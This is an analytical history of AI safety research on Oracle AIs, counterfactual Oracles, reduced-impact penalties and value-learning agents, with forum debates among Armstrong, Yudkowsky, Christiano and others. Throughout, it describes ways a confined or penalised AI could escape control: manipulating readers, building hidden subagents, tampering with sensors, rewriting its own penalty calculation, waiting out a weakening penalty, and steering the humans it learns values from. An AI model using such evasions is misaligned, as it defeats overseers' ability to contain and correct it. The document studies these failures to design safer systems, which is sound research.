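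He calls the whole analysis "a generally discouraging exercise" because physical confinement is not enough and the other methods are insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He attributes this to how little work had been done on them, and hopes that modest effort will bring quick progress. He ends by allowing that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

According to LessWrong, the journal article also proposes a general architecture for an Oracle, reviews ways to measure its accuracy, and considers the psychological weaknesses of its users and which questions are safe. Armstrong refers readers of the conference paper to the journal article for utility indifference and for "proxy measures of human survival", which are measurable signs meant to indicate whether people are still alive.

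The 2012 abstract is also more cautious than the 2011 one. Armstrong wrote in 2011 that Oracles are "still strictly safer than general AIs", but in 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that Oracles "might be safer than unrestricted AI" and remain potentially dangerous. A referee may have objected to "strictly", or Sandberg and Bostrom may have been more cautious than Armstrong. The later wording is easier to defend, because none of the precautions is known to work against a system much more intelligent than the people controlling it.

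### Is a safe Oracle easier to build?

Armstrong works on Oracles, despite the discouraging results, mainly because he thinks people with different values could agree on what to build. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and utilitarians each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, so they would want different machines. If they built Oracles instead, they could all use the same specification, an AI that stays confined and answers questions accurately.

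Armstrong makes the difference more precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Human values need a very long description, while "stay in the box and answer accurately" seems to need only a short one. By this measure, a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe Oracle, though he warns against taking the figure too literally.

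Even if every group would accept the same specification, it does not follow that the specification is short. Armstrong himself explains that "stay in the box" leaves a lot undefined. The designers have to decide whether "the Oracle" includes copies of its program, slightly altered copies, and different programs that behave alike. They also have to decide which effects count as leaving the box, since waste heat will always get out. Yudkowsky's point about the hard drive is similar.

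Later in the same paper, Armstrong writes that the friendliness problem is "not much simpler" for an Oracle, and that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle could most likely design a friendly general AI. This can be reconciled with the argument about agreement if that argument concerns an Oracle whose safety comes partly from confinement, while the later claim concerns one whose safety comes from its goals alone. On that reading, Oracles are easier to make safe only to the extent that confinement helps.

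Muehlhauser, of the Singularity Institute, took the opposite view in a classification of Oracles that he based on an old draft by Dewey and posted on LessWrong in about 2011. According to LessWrong's summary, an Oracle that pursues goals affects the world through its answers, even if it has no other way to act. Its goals must therefore be fully compatible with human ones, and designers who could ensure that might as well build a friendly AI directly.

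Muehlhauser and Dewey are right that answers can be powerful, and the FHI authors agree. But confinement can be useful without making an Oracle completely safe. A system that can influence the world only through text gives its designers fewer things to guard against than one that also controls machines. How much this helps depends on how persuasive the text can be, which both sides were guessing at.

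### The argument over "tool AI"

Three weeks before the article went online, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected "tool AI". According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he had introduced the idea in July 2011, in a discussion of an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the institute.

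The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives his definitions. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to people. In the post's example, an AI is given the task of preventing human suffering and finds two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, the user can read the first plan and reject it.

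Karnofsky insisted that a tool was not an Oracle. He wrote that most discussions he had seen presented an Oracle as an unfriendly AI trapped in a box. In others, it had a carefully designed wish to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard to build as friendliness. A tool, in his view, had no wishes. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* similarly said that an Oracle has a lasting utility function to do with giving good advice, while a tool does not.

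FHI's work played only a small part in the exchange. One commenter objected that Karnofsky had misunderstood the term "Oracle AI", and that it had always meant an AI with a utility function of answering questions. As evidence, he cited several people, including Armstrong, and a 2007 email by Yudkowsky. Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because Karnofsky was distinguishing his idea from both kinds of Oracle.

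The conference paper partly supports both sides. Armstrong describes its subject as the problem of "boxing" a potentially unfriendly superintelligence, which is almost exactly what Karnofsky thought an Oracle was. But in the part on motivational control, he looks for goals that would lead the Oracle to stay in the box and answer truthfully. The objector was therefore wrong to say that "Oracle" had only one established meaning.

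In his reply to Karnofsky, which does not discuss the FHI article, Yudkowsky treated a tool as a kind of Oracle and argued that it would need much of the same safety work. The tool would have to model the world, search a space of plans far too large to check one by one, and explain the result to someone who may be unable to verify it. He also argued that rewarding the system for accurate predictions that people understand would not help much. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease, the AI answers that he will certainly die soon, and the prediction comes true because he gives up.

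According to Oxford's dates, the journal accepted the article thirteen days after Karnofsky's essay appeared, so the exchange probably came too late to affect it. Armstrong did, however, try to solve the patient's problem in his next Oracle paper.

### The counterfactual Oracle

In November 2017 Armstrong released a paper on good and safe uses of Oracles, at first under his name alone and later with Xavier O'Rorke as co-author. Armstrong and O'Rorke pessimistically assume that an Oracle will manipulate its readers if doing so earns it more reward, which is the score the designers' system gives it for an answer. They describe two designs that should be safe and useful even under this assumption.

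The first is the counterfactual Oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. After the Oracle has produced an answer, but before anyone sees it, a separate mechanism decides whether to erase it. If the mechanism erases the answer, no person reads it, but an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise people read the answer and use it, and the Oracle gets nothing, however accurate it was. The rule is:

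Reward = I<sub>E</sub> × S(answer, outcome)

Here E is the erasure, I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a score for accuracy. The expected reward for an answer *a* is therefore:

P(E) × (expected value of S, given *a* and E)

The Oracle cannot change P(E), so it does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. An answer's effects on its readers do not affect the formula's result, because every case with readers contributes zero.

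Suppose an Oracle forecasts a share's price one month ahead, and its score is minus the square of the error. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If people read a forecast of 0, they will panic and the price will fall to 0.

| Forecast | Expected score if people read it and it counts | Expected reward with erasure in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
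| 100 | −100, if reading it changes nothing | 0.01 × (−100) = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 × (−10,100) = −101 |

An ordinary Oracle, whose score always counts, forecasts 0 and ruins the company, while the counterfactual Oracle forecasts 100. The counterfactual Oracle can predict just as well that a forecast of 0 would cause a panic, but the panic would not raise its score.

The design depends on the Oracle having no influence over whether its answer is erased. In this example every score is negative, so the Oracle would prefer that its answer not be erased, because it would then get 0. With positive scores it would prefer erasure. Armstrong had faced a similar difficulty with the detonator in 2010.

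A counterfactual Oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody received them, which is a limitation but sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of people who ask an Oracle about future dangers so they can prevent them. If they succeed, the Oracle's warning turns out false. An Oracle rewarded only for predictions that come true after people have read them therefore has a reason to avoid such warnings, but a counterfactual Oracle does not.

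Armstrong and O'Rorke call their second design the low-bandwidth Oracle. It may choose only from a limited list of answers. If it has to say which of eight drugs to test first, for instance, its answer can convey at most 3 bits (log₂ 8). Unlike the counterfactual Oracle, it can be rewarded for answers that people read. It is best suited to questions that people can break into small parts, verifying each answer independently before they ask the next.

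Both designs require separate episodes, so that the reward for one answer doesn't depend on what happens after later ones. They also require care when people use several Oracles, because answers that are harmless individually may be harmful when read together. In 2011 Armstrong had suggested comparing several Oracles to check their honesty, but by 2017 he and O'Rorke treated using more than one as a risk that needed its own precautions.

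Most of the ideas were in the earlier papers. Armstrong had already proposed short answers and indifference to the effects of answers, and in a LessWrong comment on indifference he had explained that the aim was an AI that behaved as if nobody would read its printout. The 2017 article added a rule that produces this behaviour, from which anyone can work out what the Oracle will prefer. The rule is also simpler than the 2010 filter, since the designers only have to withhold the reward whenever someone reads the answer. However, the method is narrower, because it covers only questions that an automatic system can score.

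In 2019 Armstrong returned to the forum with the designs and offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such Oracles. The contest drew 154 comments, more than twice as many as his 2011 post on why safe Oracles are easier. In another LessWrong post that year, Wei Dai equated the counterfactual Oracle with "online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes". Supervised learning means training a system on examples with known answers. The comparison follows from the reward rule, because the Oracle learns only from the erased episodes.

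This also means the operators lose some answers they might have wanted to read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* changes the design so that erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. In the real world, the mechanism no longer has to withhold answers from the operators.

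## How did reduced impact go from forum posts to the 2017 paper?

The Oracle designs keep an AI safe by letting it do almost nothing except answer questions. In 2012 Armstrong began working on a more ambitious aim, which he called reduced impact. The AI could have tools and move around freely, and its goal could be as crude as making paperclips, but it would leave the rest of the world roughly unchanged. He developed the idea in at least five LessWrong posts over three years. He and Levinstein then wrote a paper on it, which became public in May 2017 under the name "low impact".

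### From two AIs to one

Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, began with a chess example. A person playing the chess computer Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can predict that he will lose, because he knows its goal is to win. Likewise, if a superintelligent AI's goal is to cover the universe in smiley faces, that goal is the most useful fact anyone could have about the future, and the name of the next US president hardly matters. Conversely, Armstrong argued, if an AI has little impact, knowing its goal should be of little help in predicting the future, and the world should look much the same without the AI. He wanted to measure the difference numerically and build that measure into the AI's motivation. He posted mainly to ask whether anyone knew of suitable mathematics, and he thanked Christiano for help.

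It is hard to define what the world would be like without an AI that is already running, so the post reuses the random event from Armstrong's 2010 report on indifference. A "master" AI can only write the source code of a "disciple" AI. The code travels down a wire, and a random event X nearly always lets it through but occasionally erases it. The master receives a penalty for the difference between the future in which the code arrives and the future in which it doesn't.

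A year later, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong imagined the two AIs in a box with tools, a bomb that would explode after an hour, and a cloud of chaotically moving antimatter around the outside. The bomb was there to wipe out the small traces of harmless work, not to contain the disciple, which he assumed could easily escape. If the disciple built one paperclip and stayed in the box, nobody could later use that fact to predict anything. The explosion would destroy the paperclip too, but Armstrong first wanted to know whether the idea worked at all. "Domesticating" refers to "domesticity", Bostrom's word for reduced impact.

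One commenter preferred a single AI that compared the real world with a model in which a resistor had taken the AI's place. Someone, evidently Armstrong, replied that "what could have gone differently in the past" seems harder to define than the result of a future random event. By November 2013, however, in *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong had replaced the master and the disciple with a single AI. An electron travelling down a wire switches it on, with a tiny chance of failing. The 2017 paper keeps this arrangement. The commenter may have prompted the change, though Armstrong does not mention him.

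People were already treating the posts as research literature before any paper by Armstrong and Levinstein was available. MIRI's research guide of November 2014 linked to all three.

### The penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI this utility function:

U = *u* − μR

Here *u* measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters compared with success. The designers must limit *u*, or the AI could accept any penalty in return for enough paperclips. In the 2012 post, utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays level. The limit should also be easy to approach, so the AI has little to gain from drastic methods.

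In the paper, X is the event that the starting signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that something, perhaps an unstable gas around the wire, blocks it. R compares the probabilities of various futures given X with their probabilities given ¬X. A conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is, so the designers can make ¬X as rare as they like and still use it for comparison.

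Suppose the AI sorts all possible futures into three classes, A, B and C, and R is the largest change in the probability of any class. Let μ be 10.

| Plan | A | B | C | R | *u* | *u* − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (same as ¬X) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drastic plan | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1 | −6.4 |

The modest plan changes the three probabilities by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so R is 0.02. The drastic plan does the job slightly better but raises the probability of a future in class C by 0.74, to near certainty. The AI therefore chooses the modest plan. It would do the same for any μ between about 0.14 and 45, so the designers would not need to choose μ precisely.

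Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that real cases are this favorable. The mere fact that an AI did something might get into the news and affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. If this raises R for the modest plan to 0.7, the modest plan is never the best choice. The AI does nothing when μ is above about 1.35 and chooses the drastic plan when μ is below that. Designers who started with a large μ and lowered it step by step would see the AI do nothing until it did something dangerous.

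A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out another danger in lowering μ gradually. An AI that expects the reduction has a reason to do nothing until the penalty is too weak to restrain it. Armstrong had mentioned the risk of "deliberate inaction" in February 2013, but the paper omits it.

### Measuring impact

The AI cannot compare the probability of each complete world given X and given ¬X. Every world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong's answer in 2012 was "coarse-graining", which means treating worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of measurements, such as pesticide use on strawberries and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. The paper gives more serious examples, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It also changes the post's "twenty (million) questions"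 to twenty billion.

If V<sub>w</sub> is the list of all these values in the world *w*, the penalty is:

R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

The worked example uses this measure with three classes instead of an astronomical number. Nobody has to take the measurements, because they only define the classes. The AI estimates the probabilities. The hope is that, with so many unrelated quantities, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing at least some of them.

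The paper's formula seems worse than the post's here. In 2012 Armstrong added up the differences over all classes, but the paper takes only the largest. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely classes of futures, and that with it there are a million entirely different ones, also equally likely. The AI has changed everything, but no class has changed in probability by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. The sum of the differences would be 2, the highest possible value. Under the paper's formula, an AI that took over the world and chose the details at random would receive almost no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, but they don't discuss this problem.

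The formula also contradicts their remark that R has no upper limit. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed μ. Once an AI has reached that maximum, it can do further damage without increasing the penalty.

Their next measure, how much it would matter to learn whether the AI had started, is closer to the thought about Deep Blue. In 2012 Armstrong had no clear way to measure this. He could see that a president's name matters more than the name of a plant in his garden, but the plant also affects every particle around it, and its effects reach the sun within minutes. In February 2013 he called this approach his most promising, but the penalty he then wrote down was again a sum of differences in probability, restricted to the time after the explosion.

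The paper solves the problem by measuring importance in terms of utility. The designers, or perhaps another AI, choose a large set 𝒰 of utility functions that covers more or less everything people might care about, and a large set ℱ of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Then:

R = max |E(*u*′ | S, X) − E(*u*′ | S, ¬X)|

The maximum is over every utility function *u*′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. For example, if *u*′ is the number of people alive in 2100, the AI has to choose a plan under which learning that it had started would hardly change anyone's estimate of that number, whatever else they knew. Unlike the coarse-grained measure, this one needs some idea of what people value, though a very rough idea may be enough.

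The post had also suggested comparing how important other facts are with and without the AI. Normally, the name of the next president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of light and sound can take control of a human mind. If an AI plans to seize power, the order is presumably reversed. Armstrong thought this test could be very powerful, but the paper mentions it only in passing.

The measure based on undetectability comes from *Reduced impact AI*. If someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong applied this test to the AI by imagining a much more powerful reasoner that examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and tries to work out whether the AI ever ran. In the paper, P stands for the probabilities this ideal reasoner would assign, E′ for the real AI's estimate of them, *g* for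 what the slice contains and *b* for background information:

R = E′(|P(*g* | X, *b*) − P(*g* | ¬X, *b*)|)

R is zero if even the ideal reasoner could not tell. But a reasoner with access to every particle in the slice might always be able to tell, however careful the AI was. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore add a version in which the reasoner sees only a random share ρ of the data. In this version, R is the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio between the two probabilities, taken in either direction, exceeds 10.

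As written, this gets the penalty backwards. If an AI covers the Earth in factories, a billionth of the data may be enough to reveal it, so R is 0.000000001. If another builds one paperclip in secret, the reasoner may need half the data, so R is 0.5, and the harmless AI gets a much larger penalty. This is surely a slip, since the text correctly describes R as the amount of information needed for detection. Using 1 − R would fix it. A journal referee would probably have noticed the error.

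A reader of the 2013 post suggested that the AI could do whatever it wanted for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would also have to overtake the light that had already left the solar system and replace it with false pictures of happy people. He proposed making the deception even harder by using more exact data at greater distances from Earth. He also liked the suggestion of examining a longer period instead of a thin slice of time. The paper includes neither refinement.

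Finally, the AI could compare only the shapes of the two distributions, ignoring what the worlds are like. Without a powerful AI, the future is probably spread over many possibilities, while an AI that optimises everything may concentrate it on a few. In 2012, Armstrong had suggested comparing means, variances, peaks and "sexiness of the graph".

The usual measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't help here because it is infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows, and these two share no worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences instead, the simplest of which adds up the squared differences in probability. For distributions that share no worlds, this equals the sum of all the squared probabilities. If the two futures are each spread evenly over a million worlds, the total is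 0.000002. If the AI forces the future into a single world, it is just over 1. The measure can therefore detect a future that has become too predictable, but an AI that randomised its actions would escape it too. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that a future can look normal by such a measure even if the AI has optimised it.

### Getting some work out of the AI

An AI with no impact is useless, so the designers have to allow the effects they want. In *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for Earth, and governments have built a giant laser on the moon but need an AI to aim it. Saving the planet would be a large impact, so Armstrong gave the AI an output channel and conditioned both sides of the comparison on its message, O. Given that O came out, the rest of the future should look the same whether or not the AI ran. The AI may therefore change the world by sending coordinates, but not in any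 other way. This restriction does not make the message itself any less dangerous.

The comparison only makes sense if the same message is possible without the AI, so Armstrong imagined a noisy gas that could produce it by chance. Dewey objected that the gas would not be the most likely explanation. Someone who saw perfect coordinates come down the wire, and knew that the starting signal had failed, would conclude that the AI had started in some other way, perhaps because of a cosmic ray. Armstrong corrected the formula by specifying that in the world without the AI, the gas had produced the message.

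A commenter thought that even this might fail. The chance of a particular 100-byte message coming from random noise is about 1 in 10<sup>241</sup>. Almost any other explanation is more likely, even that aliens controlled the gas as a prank. An AI that reasons from such an explanation may have very odd ideas about what leaving the world unchanged would mean.

The paper's formulas omit Dewey's correction and use the same O on both sides. But Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest another solution, which is to put something else in the box that can write sensible messages, such as a chatbot or a person. A coherent message is then no longer strange if the AI fails to start. However, this gives the AI a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more.

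Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by conditioning on success instead of on the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI isn't running. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the owners announce a year later that the advice was good. Without the AI, this would happen with probability 1/1000. The AI must ensure that, if the owners make the announcement, the world resembles one in which they made it after a lucky random choice. It can meet this condition by picking the best stock, but not by taking control of the market. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump", because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

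### Two AIs and an asteroid

By April 2015 Armstrong had come to feel that using an output channel was cheating, and on the 17th he posted another way of aiming the laser, this time at an asteroid. In the paper's slightly different version, one AI, Alice, works out the *x*-coordinate and another, Bob, works out the *y*-coordinate. Each has a utility function that counts only the worlds in which the other never starts. In the post, both AIs run, but each assumes that something has scrambled the other's signal.

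In the worlds that matter to Alice, nobody provides a correct *y*-coordinate, so the laser will miss no matter what she does. Giving the right *x*-coordinate therefore earns her a full score for the task and has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about *y*. In reality both are almost certainly running, so the laser hits the asteroid. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing to start, the plan has a 0.999², or about 99.8%, chance of working.

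One reader objected that Alice must give some probability to the right *y*-coordinate arriving by another route. She should, but that probability can be small. If a scrambled signal has one chance in a thousand of being correct, the expected effect of her answer is a thousandth of the effect of saving the planet, and she can still give the answer if μ is not too high. Another reader asked why Armstrong needed two AIs if he could already make one act on a false assumption. He replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, while reduced impact is easier and a false assumption easier still. Combining those two, he said, might make the harder definition unnecessary.

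The paper has no specific answer to a third objection. In the worlds that count for Alice, the asteroid hits the Earth, so she has no reason to avoid harm that would occur only afterwards. The reader imagined an AI that finances more computers with a Ponzi scheme, taking money only from people who would not have withdrawn it before the asteroid hit. By the AI's own measure this is harmless, because it expects nobody to be around to lose their savings.

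When Armstrong (2017) announced the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy commented that she doubted the asteroid case was useful. She argued that if people had an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe AI that only did mathematics could solve the problem. But if they wanted the AI to work out the physics itself, she said, the "correct" coordinate might be one that affected the world in some unintended way. Another commenter replied that the asteroid was only meant to show how two separate AIs could work together while each kept its impact low.

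In the first post, Armstrong acknowledged what he called the subagent problem. The trick works if the AIs only send numbers. But if Alice can build a robot, she may build one that behaves well when Bob is off and disastrously when he is on. She loses nothing by this, since only the worlds without Bob count. In *High impact from low impact, continued*, posted eleven days later, he proposed adding a third part to the AI's utility, alongside the task and the penalty. A hypothetical superintelligence that saw everything the AI sent out should be unable to deduce that it mattered whether the other AI was on or off. A robot whose program contained no hidden reference to Bob would probably behave the same way whether he was on or off.

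Armstrong and Levinstein drop this test and ask instead whether an AI could learn general concepts of low impact, which might include "don't take over the world", in the worlds without the other AI and then apply them in the real one. But "do nothing if the other AI is off and start a nuclear war if it is on" fits the worlds without the other AI equally well. People find the second concept artificial, but it is hard to explain why in terms a program could use. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he defined as green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. They say research on the problem is "ongoing", so on paper the method works only for AIs that cannot move around or build things.

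### The objections of 2012

Yudkowsky started the longest argument under *The mathematics of reduced impact* because he thought Armstrong's approach was entirely wrong. Even an AI's smallest movements have consequences that grow with time. Yudkowsky expected an AI with a coarse-grained penalty to spread nanotechnology across the world to cancel these consequences and force events back to their original course. He called a huge penalty over the whole world "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

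In his example, someone asks an Oracle whether a certain program ever stops, and it answers "yes". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The Oracle realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano shared some of Yudkowsky's pessimism, but he didn't think butterfly effects were the problem. The penalty depends on what the AI believes, and the AI cannot predict which sneeze will prevent which hurricane. He compared a hurricane to the combined result of a million yes-or-no events, where changing any one of them changes the outcome. If the AI is even slightly unsure about most of the others, knowing about the sneeze changes its prediction by almost nothing. Suppose there are only a hundred other events and the AI predicts each with 90% confidence. The sneeze then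 changes the probability it assigns to a hurricane by 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.0000000002.

The commenter wedrifid, who sided with Yudkowsky, disputed this at first, then changed the example so that the program stops only if a certain theorem is true. The answer "yes" will lead researchers to a new understanding of physics, then to a new source of energy, and finally to large changes in society, all of which the AI can foresee. Yudkowsky congratulated him and said he would have used a similar case, in which an answer causes a researcher to leave his partner and the Oracle does everything it can to reunite them. The objection requires only one predictable effect, so Christiano's argument about chaos no longer applies.

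Christiano answered that the penalty could cover only the next hour and only the world outside the box. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read when the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from giving the AI a goal that ended after an hour, limiting its output and blowing up the computer. He could not see that the impact measure made the plan any safer. Christiano called it a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had argued for so long only because butterfly effects did not seem to be an issue. He was more sceptical than Armstrong that an AI could keep its impact low and still do useful work. Yudkowsky made the stronger argument, although the hurricane he first used was a poor example.

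Christiano and Armstrong also replied that the AI can always do nothing. If *u* is at most 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 is worthwhile. Armstrong added that the measurements should be many and chaotic, and that the penalty should depend on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seized the world and later put everything back would still be penalized for the seizure. In his example, if the AI could foresee that news of its success would move the Dow Jones index, it would do nothing.

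But besides doing nothing, the AI can avoid most of the penalty by pushing the measurements back towards what they would otherwise have been. Suppose, with μ = 10 again, that an answer is worth 1 and has predictable consequences that give an R of 0.7. Answering is then worth 1 − 7 = −6, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI can answer and then push the measurements back until R is only 0.02, the total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it will choose this option. Yudkowsky's objection therefore fails only if at least one measurement reveals the effort of pushing the others back. Armstrong hoped that a measurement such as the quantity of iron in the upper atmosphere would show the presence of nanotechnology.

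Armstrong and Levinstein answer the part of the objection about chaos. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for a different candidate, which decides the election. This is a large effect, but not a high impact in their sense, because nobody could have predicted it. They accept that foreseeable effects, such as news about the AI, may force it to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact, and they offer the output channel and the other loopholes as ways to avoid this. But they don't discuss an AI that works to cancel its own effects, and their coarse-graining formula leaves out the maximum over time, which was Armstrong's best protection against such behavior.

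Other readers worried about the measurements. One pointed out that a program has no direct access to the iron in the atmosphere, only to sensors, and that the AI could tamper with these or with its own beliefs. Armstrong thought it much easier to define iron and position for an AI than to define love. In the paper, Armstrong and Levinstein go further and argue that exact definitions are unnecessary. If the closing number of the Shanghai stock exchange means only the signal on a particular wire, it still helps to sort worlds into classes, even worlds in which the exchange does not exist. This is a good answer to the problem of definition but not to the problem of tampering. In a footnote, they admit that a sufficiently powerful AI could gain control of the world and set the measurements to any values it liked, and they want the penalty to stop it before then.

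Another commenter quoted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. The commenter thought Armstrong's millions of constraints were of the second kind. He guessed that someone much cleverer than the designers would have a 1% chance of finding a loophole at each attempt, or about a 70% chance within a year if they tried every three days. Armstrong replied that the lack of an obvious flaw still counted for something. The paper adds that the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so finding a loophole should quickly become harder. But it ends with a point close to Hoare's, that people who repair an idea one fault at a time stop "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be long before it is safe.

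A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* seems to have had more influence on the paper, or at least to have anticipated it. He noted that if the penalty R depends on the AI's own probability calculations, the AI may alter the part of itself that does them so that R is always zero, and then optimise the universe. Armstrong had already suggested in the post that designers could define these calculations abstractly. The paper lists this kind of self-modification first among the method's specific problems. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI committed to low impact will want its later versions to share the commitment, but they don't find the argument fully reassuring.

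### What the paper kept, and what Levinstein added

Nearly every main idea in the paper appears in an earlier post, though often in a different form.

| Part of the paper | Earlier version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-graining | Early 2012 | The largest difference replaces the sum |
| Importance of knowing X | Early 2012 and February 2013 | A set of utility functions now measures importance |
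| Undetectability | November 2013 | A new version counts the data needed to detect the AI |
| Comparing distributions | Early 2012 | Bregman divergences are new |
| Output channel | November 2013 | Dewey's correction is missing from the formula |
| Two AIs and the asteroid | April 2015 | Each AI assumes the other is off, not that its signal is scrambled |

The paper's references don't show this. Three footnotes give the URLs of seven LessWrong posts, but these cover side issues such as grue, and none of them is in the table. The posts in the table acknowledge help from Christiano and Dewey, but the paper cites them only for other work.

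One of the seven posts cited in the footnotes is from 6 July 2015, so Armstrong and Levinstein cannot have finished the paper before then. It appeared almost two years later. In the announcement, which is also on LessWrong as *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, Armstrong called the paper a write-up of ideas "we've had".

Neither the paper nor the announcement explains who wrote what. Levinstein may well have contributed the passage on Bregman divergences, which cites statistical work on scoring rules, a way of grading probability estimates that philosophers of probability also use. He may also have contributed a footnote on whether to compare worlds by conditional probability or by what X would cause. These parts sound the most like a philosopher's work and have no clear source in the posts. But Armstrong is a mathematician and could have written them. He is also the corresponding author,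 and the paper mentions his plans for further work but none of Levinstein's. Most likely, Levinstein helped make Armstrong's existing ideas more orderly and precise.

### Later impact measures

In August 2019 two LessWrong posts surveyed impact measures, one covering "early" ones and the other "recent" ones, and both linked to the 2012 post. By then other researchers had turned to simpler problems that they could test in small simulated worlds, such as getting an agent to cross a room without breaking a vase.

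Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent can never get back to a world in which the vase is whole. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. These goals resemble the set of utility functions in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, but Armstrong and Levinstein measure the expected value of each function, while Turner measures how much the agent could get if it tried. An agent that gathers power without using it may leave the expected values unchanged, but it greatly increases what it could achieve, so Turner's penalty applies.

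Both groups also dealt with Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would work to cancel its own effects. They compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than comparing the world with one in which the agent never started. Past effects are then part of the starting point, so the agent gains nothing by undoing them. But this also removes a reason to make useful repairs. If the agent leaves a door open and the wind is about to knock over a vase, closing the door no longer reduces its penalty.

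The subagent problem has lasted longer. In later posts, Armstrong argued that an agent could avoid Turner's penalty by building a second agent to act for it while keeping its own measured abilities unchanged.

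## How did indifference enter work with MIRI and DeepMind?

While Armstrong was working on reduced impact, he returned to indifference, his 2010 method for giving an AI no preference about how one chosen event turns out. He first adapted it alone, for agents whose values change as they learn. Then he and three MIRI researchers applied it to a shutdown button. He also looked for an equivalent in machines that learn by trial and error, working with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind.

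### Cake or death

Writing down everything people value is hard, so several researchers, including Dewey, proposed agents that learn values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that such an agent already has some values and will act on them while it learns others. It can question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or consult only those who will give the answer its existing values favor. In extreme cases it could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

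His example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, each worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is right, at no cost. The agent should rate an action *a* by this formula:

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × Σ<sub>u</sub> *u*(*w*) × P(C(*u*) | *w*)

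Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a possible world, and C(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function. The agent judges each world by the values that are probably correct in that world.

This fails if the designers mistakenly replace P(C(*u*) | *w*) with P(C(*u*) | *e*, *a*), because the agent then judges its future actions by its present uncertainty. It values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, whatever the programmer is going to say. Asking leads to the cake or the deaths with equal probability, so it is worth 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With the correct formula, the agent values the cake at 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and the deaths at 3 in the world where he says "death". Asking is then worth 2, so the agent asks.

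But suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the expected probability that a utility function is correct:

E(P(C(*u*) | *a*)) = P(C(*u*))

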